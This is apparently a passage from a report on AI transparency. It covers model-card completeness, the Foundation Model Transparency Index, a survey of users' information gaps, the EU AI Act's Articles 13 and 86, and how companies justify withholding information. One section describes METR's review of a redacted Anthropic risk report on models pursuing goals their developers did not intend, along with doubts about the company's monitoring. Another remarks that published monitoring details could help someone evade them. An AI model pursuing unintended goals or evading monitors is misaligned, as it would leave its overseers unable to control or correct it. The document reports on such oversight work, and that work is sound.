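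*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, November 2026) proposed a compromise called "shared evidence with audience-specific views". Developers keep one record of the claims, evidence, assumptions and disagreements, and write several explanations from it. In each explanation, they state what they have simplified and give readers access to the supporting material or to someone with the relevant expertise. When the evidence changes, they review every explanation that depends on it.

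In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a community is choosing between energy projects, and the public account of the forecasts leaves out the uncertainty included in the technical account. A named person compares the two and corrects or withdraws the misleading one, and the decision-making body considers whether to revisit its decision. The proposal also asks people to explain a trade-off in an unfamiliar case, which tests understanding better than asking whether they found the text clear.

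All three XstrAI versions came from the same fixed evidence, but the patient version still departed from it, so the record is not enough by itself. The record did make the departure measurable, and a developer could set a minimum score for agreement on direction and refuse to publish any version below it.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Keeping the versions consistent takes work, and one version may be enough when readers have similar needs. Privacy rules may prevent some readers from seeing the evidence. A shared record can also become the authorised interpretation, so outsiders may need to produce independent accounts. For example, the health program used cost as a proxy for need, and every explanation of it could match the record and still mislead readers.

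The pattern is most attractive if readers can choose their own version and open the others, so that the system does not have to infer anything about them. A patient with a degree in statistics could read the version for data scientists, and a tired doctor could start with the one for patients.

Nobody has yet tested the pattern on people. A useful experiment would be to give patients, clinicians and data scientists all three of XstrAI's versions, with an error planted in some of the predictions. If patients caught more errors with the version written for them than with the others, that would be a good reason to adapt the text for each audience. If one version worked best for everyone, developers could publish that one and link it to the evidence.

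## Surveys and document reviews of AI transparency

Linking an explanation to its evidence helps only if the evidence is published and readers know where to find it. Reviews of developers' documents can show what is published, and surveys can show whether people notice it. Both suggest that the usual documents are more useful to people who build AI than to people who use it, though the reasons are less clear.

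### Model cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model in the way a datasheet describes a dataset. Its template covers the model's basic details, intended use, training and test data, performance measures, results for different groups, ethical considerations and known weaknesses. The intended-use section has separate fields for the main uses, the main users, and uses the developer advises against.

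The main users of the medical school's screening program would be admissions officers. Applicants might appear on the card as groups whose results the school compares, or as people the program could harm. But the template has no field for what an applicant should be told or where she can complain.

Developers often leave much of the model card template empty. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (about 43 percent) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. A program identified the completed sections by searching each card for keywords.

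| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers most often filled in the section most useful to other developers. When they did describe a model's uses, they mainly covered its task, how to run it, and misuse. Intended users did not emerge as a topic, although the review was not designed to count how many cards named them. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall result instead of results for each group.

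Software generated most of the environmental sections, since 542 of the 639 matched text that two model-building tools insert automatically. Developers may therefore document more if their tools do some of the work, but a tool can record electricity use much more easily than it can identify who might be harmed.

These figures are four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 more recent cards from the same site and found evaluation metrics in over 90 percent of them, but interpretability information in only about a fifth. The two reviews used different samples and definitions, so the higher figure for evaluation does not show that practice improved.

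Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards attract more users. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. Downloads rose by 2.2 percent for the first batch of 26 models, about the same as for the comparison group, and by 29 percent for the second batch of 16. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch, but this is a weak explanation because they posted the batches only a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. Download counts also don't measure whether anyone read about a model's limitations or chose a more suitable model as a result.

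### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind the best-known AI models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and components.

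Some of this fall reflects changes in the index, because the researchers rewrote the questions and made several harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored, and these six did considerably worse than the companies that prepared their own reports.

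But companies withdrew some information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that in 2024, but not in 2025, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. They also found that the three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, possibly because business customers can ask for documents before signing a contract, though they did not test this.

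A high score shows that information is public, but the people affected may still be unable to use it. The criteria in the first two editions included whether a company described its risks in a way laypeople could follow. The published definitions for 2025 cover whether the company disclosed the risks, evaluated them and let others reproduce the evaluation, but do not mention lay readers. A company could therefore score a point with a technical appendix that almost none of its customers would understand.

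### What users say they can find

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it or products based on it, and 56 who work on AI policy. It asked them how important 13 kinds of information were and whether a tool they used provided each one. The list included sources, confidence scores, independent audits and ways to challenge an answer.

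| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Aware of system cards, which document a whole product | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The researchers measured unmet needs with a gap score:

gap = importance − availability

Importance is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Availability is the percentage of "yes" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers. Users rated the importance of privacy information at about 4.6 on average. Subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100 gives roughly 91. Since 66 percent said their tool provided the information, the gap between importance and availability was 25 points. Builders' importance score was 87, and 80 percent said the information was available, so their gap was 7 points. Most of the difference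 between the two groups' gaps came from availability.

Across all 13 kinds of information, the average gap was 35 points for users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers. A note to one of the paper's charts lists 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0 instead. Both sets of figures support the main finding that users reported much larger gaps than builders.

The size of a gap is hard to interpret because the score is an average importance rating minus the percentage of people who have the feature. If everyone rated a feature 4 out of 5 and 75 percent had it, the gap would be zero, although a quarter of people would lack a feature they considered important. The score is more useful for comparing groups than for deciding when a need has been met.

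The score also leaves out everyone who didn't know whether a feature was available. For independent audits, this was 121 of the 400 respondents. If 140 of the other 279 had said "yes", the score would count availability as 50 percent, though only 35 percent of all respondents would have known of an audit. Excluding people who don't know avoids treating their ignorance as proof that the information is missing. But the score then misses another transparency problem, which is that some people cannot tell whether a system has been audited.

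The survey reached 27 countries, but just over two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa. Only 12 came from low- or lower-middle-income countries, a group that excludes South Africa, which is upper-middle-income. Their average gap was 34, compared with 30 in high-income countries, but with so few respondents, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers also recruited 110 people through their own professional networks, mainly to reach builders and policymakers. These recruits may have known more about AI documentation than others in the same jobs.

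### The gap as a sign of power

Smith and colleagues interpret the difference between users and builders as a sign of power. Builders have more influence over which documents exist and what form they take, so the documents suit them. The survey didn't test this explanation, because it measured what people thought was available, not who had decided to provide it.

Other explanations are possible. Builders may know where to look for the same information, or they may use different products, since respondents chose which tool to answer about and a developer's version can come with more documentation than a consumer app. These explanations are compatible with the one about power, because a company that puts the useful facts in a developer manual has still decided whom to serve. But the remedies differ. The company should move or rewrite a page that users can't find, but if the page doesn't exist,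 somebody has to make the company produce it.

Researchers could ask users and builders to find the same facts in the same product, then give those who failed a direct link to the page and see whether they understood it. To test the claim about power, they would also need records of who requested and who approved each feature.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that power is a less convincing explanation for needs that went unmet in every group. The gap for confidence scores was 55 points for users, 29 for builders and 30 for policymakers. The researchers recommend adding such scores, but demand alone does not show that they would help. In Ehsan and colleagues' robot experiment, people with and without AI training both trusted numbers more than they should have. A "96% confident" label is useful only if answers with that label are right about 96% of the time and people understand what it means.

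The features people wanted also depended on the situation. Twelve percent of users put a statement of the system's proper uses among their three most useful features when they imagined asking a chatbot for the location of the magnetic north pole, compared with 44 percent when they imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours. The two questions differed in both topic and stakes, so the comparison can't show which mattered more, but it is a good reason not to give the same warning with every answer.

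### Whom the law treats as the audience

Some laws called transparency laws deal mainly with whether people know they are using AI. Smith and colleagues cite Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 942 as examples. In their survey, only 13 to 15 percent of users and builders prioritized knowing that something was AI-generated, compared with a third of policymakers. The researchers would call such rules disclosure laws, so that nobody thinks the rules cover transparency as a whole.

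The AI Act has further rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Two of the Act's articles describe very different readers.

| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | An organisation that uses the system | A person affected by its decision |
| Who must supply the information | The system's provider, usually the company that developed it | The organisation that used the system |
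| Content | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| When | With the system | On request, after a decision |

Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups where appropriate. Article 86 requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation only when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not expressly entitle the person to performance figures for their group. A rejected job applicant could learn that a program ranked her low for lack of experience, but not that its rankings were less accurate for women.

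The affected person also depends on the quality of the supplier's instructions. Relying on the employer to explain is efficient when the instructions are good, because the employer knows the applicant and the supplier doesn't. But the employer can't explain anything the supplier left out.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Anyone planning to rely on either article should therefore check the amended text for the current date.

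A right to information may also be of little use without a way to act on it. Accountability is commonly described as a developer answering to a regulator. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that the regulator must answer to the public as well, or its standards will drift towards what suits the developer. People therefore need access to the documents and a right to challenge the regulator's judgement, usually in court.

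American courts make this difficult because they generally require a person to show an individual injury. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Robert Williams, who sued over a false arrest by the Detroit police and demanded changes to their use of facial recognition. The arrest gave him grounds to sue, but a group that was only more likely to be misidentified would struggle to bring a case over the biased training data. Explaining decisions to one person at a time has the same weakness, since it may never reveal that thousands of others received similar decisions.

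### An expert reader of a redacted report

AI developers sometimes show outside experts material they withhold from the public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its AI models. The evaluation group METR received an internal version, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claim that there was little risk of the models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

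Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A public reader could question the report's reasoning but could not have reached that conclusion about monitoring from the evidence Anthropic had published.

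METR had the skill and access that a critical audience needs, but little formal power. It could not make Anthropic change its monitoring, and Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR reports that the company's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. Readers still have to trust that METR would have objected to improper pressure.

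The terms were different for two documents METR published that November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

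This arrangement is better than an unexplained gap because readers know how far the conclusion depends on evidence they cannot see. They still cannot check METR's interpretation, and METR itself says much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A second reviewer with the same access would help, particularly one the company had not chosen.

### Reasons for withholding information

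Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Smith and colleagues list other reasons companies give, including intellectual property, security, privacy and the risk of copyright claims. Some of these are good reasons. Publishing the details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, and publishing training data could expose the people in it.

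Metcalf and colleagues add that a company can have an incentive not to investigate, because it may be liable for failing to act on a danger it knew about. A rule that punishes companies for what they disclose, but never for failing to look, would strengthen that incentive. One remedy is to require companies to run specified tests whether or not they expect a bad result.

A good reason for withholding information from one reader may not apply to another. A lender might reasonably refuse to publish its whole fraud model, but the same reason doesn't justify refusing to tell an applicant that it used the wrong income figure. The company should have to justify withholding each piece of information from each kind of reader, rather than claim "commercial confidentiality" for an entire document.

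### Designing documents and appeals

Smith and colleagues recommend keeping technical documents and putting the same information into forms other people can use, designed with users themselves. The evidence supports trying this, although their survey did not compare one document with another. A few changes to existing documents would be cheap:

- Name the affected people as well as the users, and tell them where to get an explanation or challenge a decision.
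- Replace empty sections with a statement such as "We have not tested this model for people over 65", so that readers do not mistake missing evidence for a good result.
- List what the company has withheld, its reason, and whether an outside reviewer has seen it.
- Give the date and version of the model.

Affected people are unlikely to search for a model card, so the organisation should put the most important facts in the decision itself. A letter refusing a loan could state which information the lender used, how and by when to correct it, and which team will review the case. The reviewers need access to the original records and the authority to reverse the decision. If they can only run the same program again, an applicant whose income was recorded correctly will get the same answer, even if the program is unfair.

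Organisations should also examine cases in which nobody appealed. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 20 win. The lender can't infer from this 40 percent success rate how many of the other 950 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, or people with little time less likely. If staff reviewed a random 100 of those 950 and found 10 mistakes, their best estimate would be that the appeals process had missed about 95 wrongful refusals. The lender could then look for a common cause and contact the people affected without waiting for them to complain.
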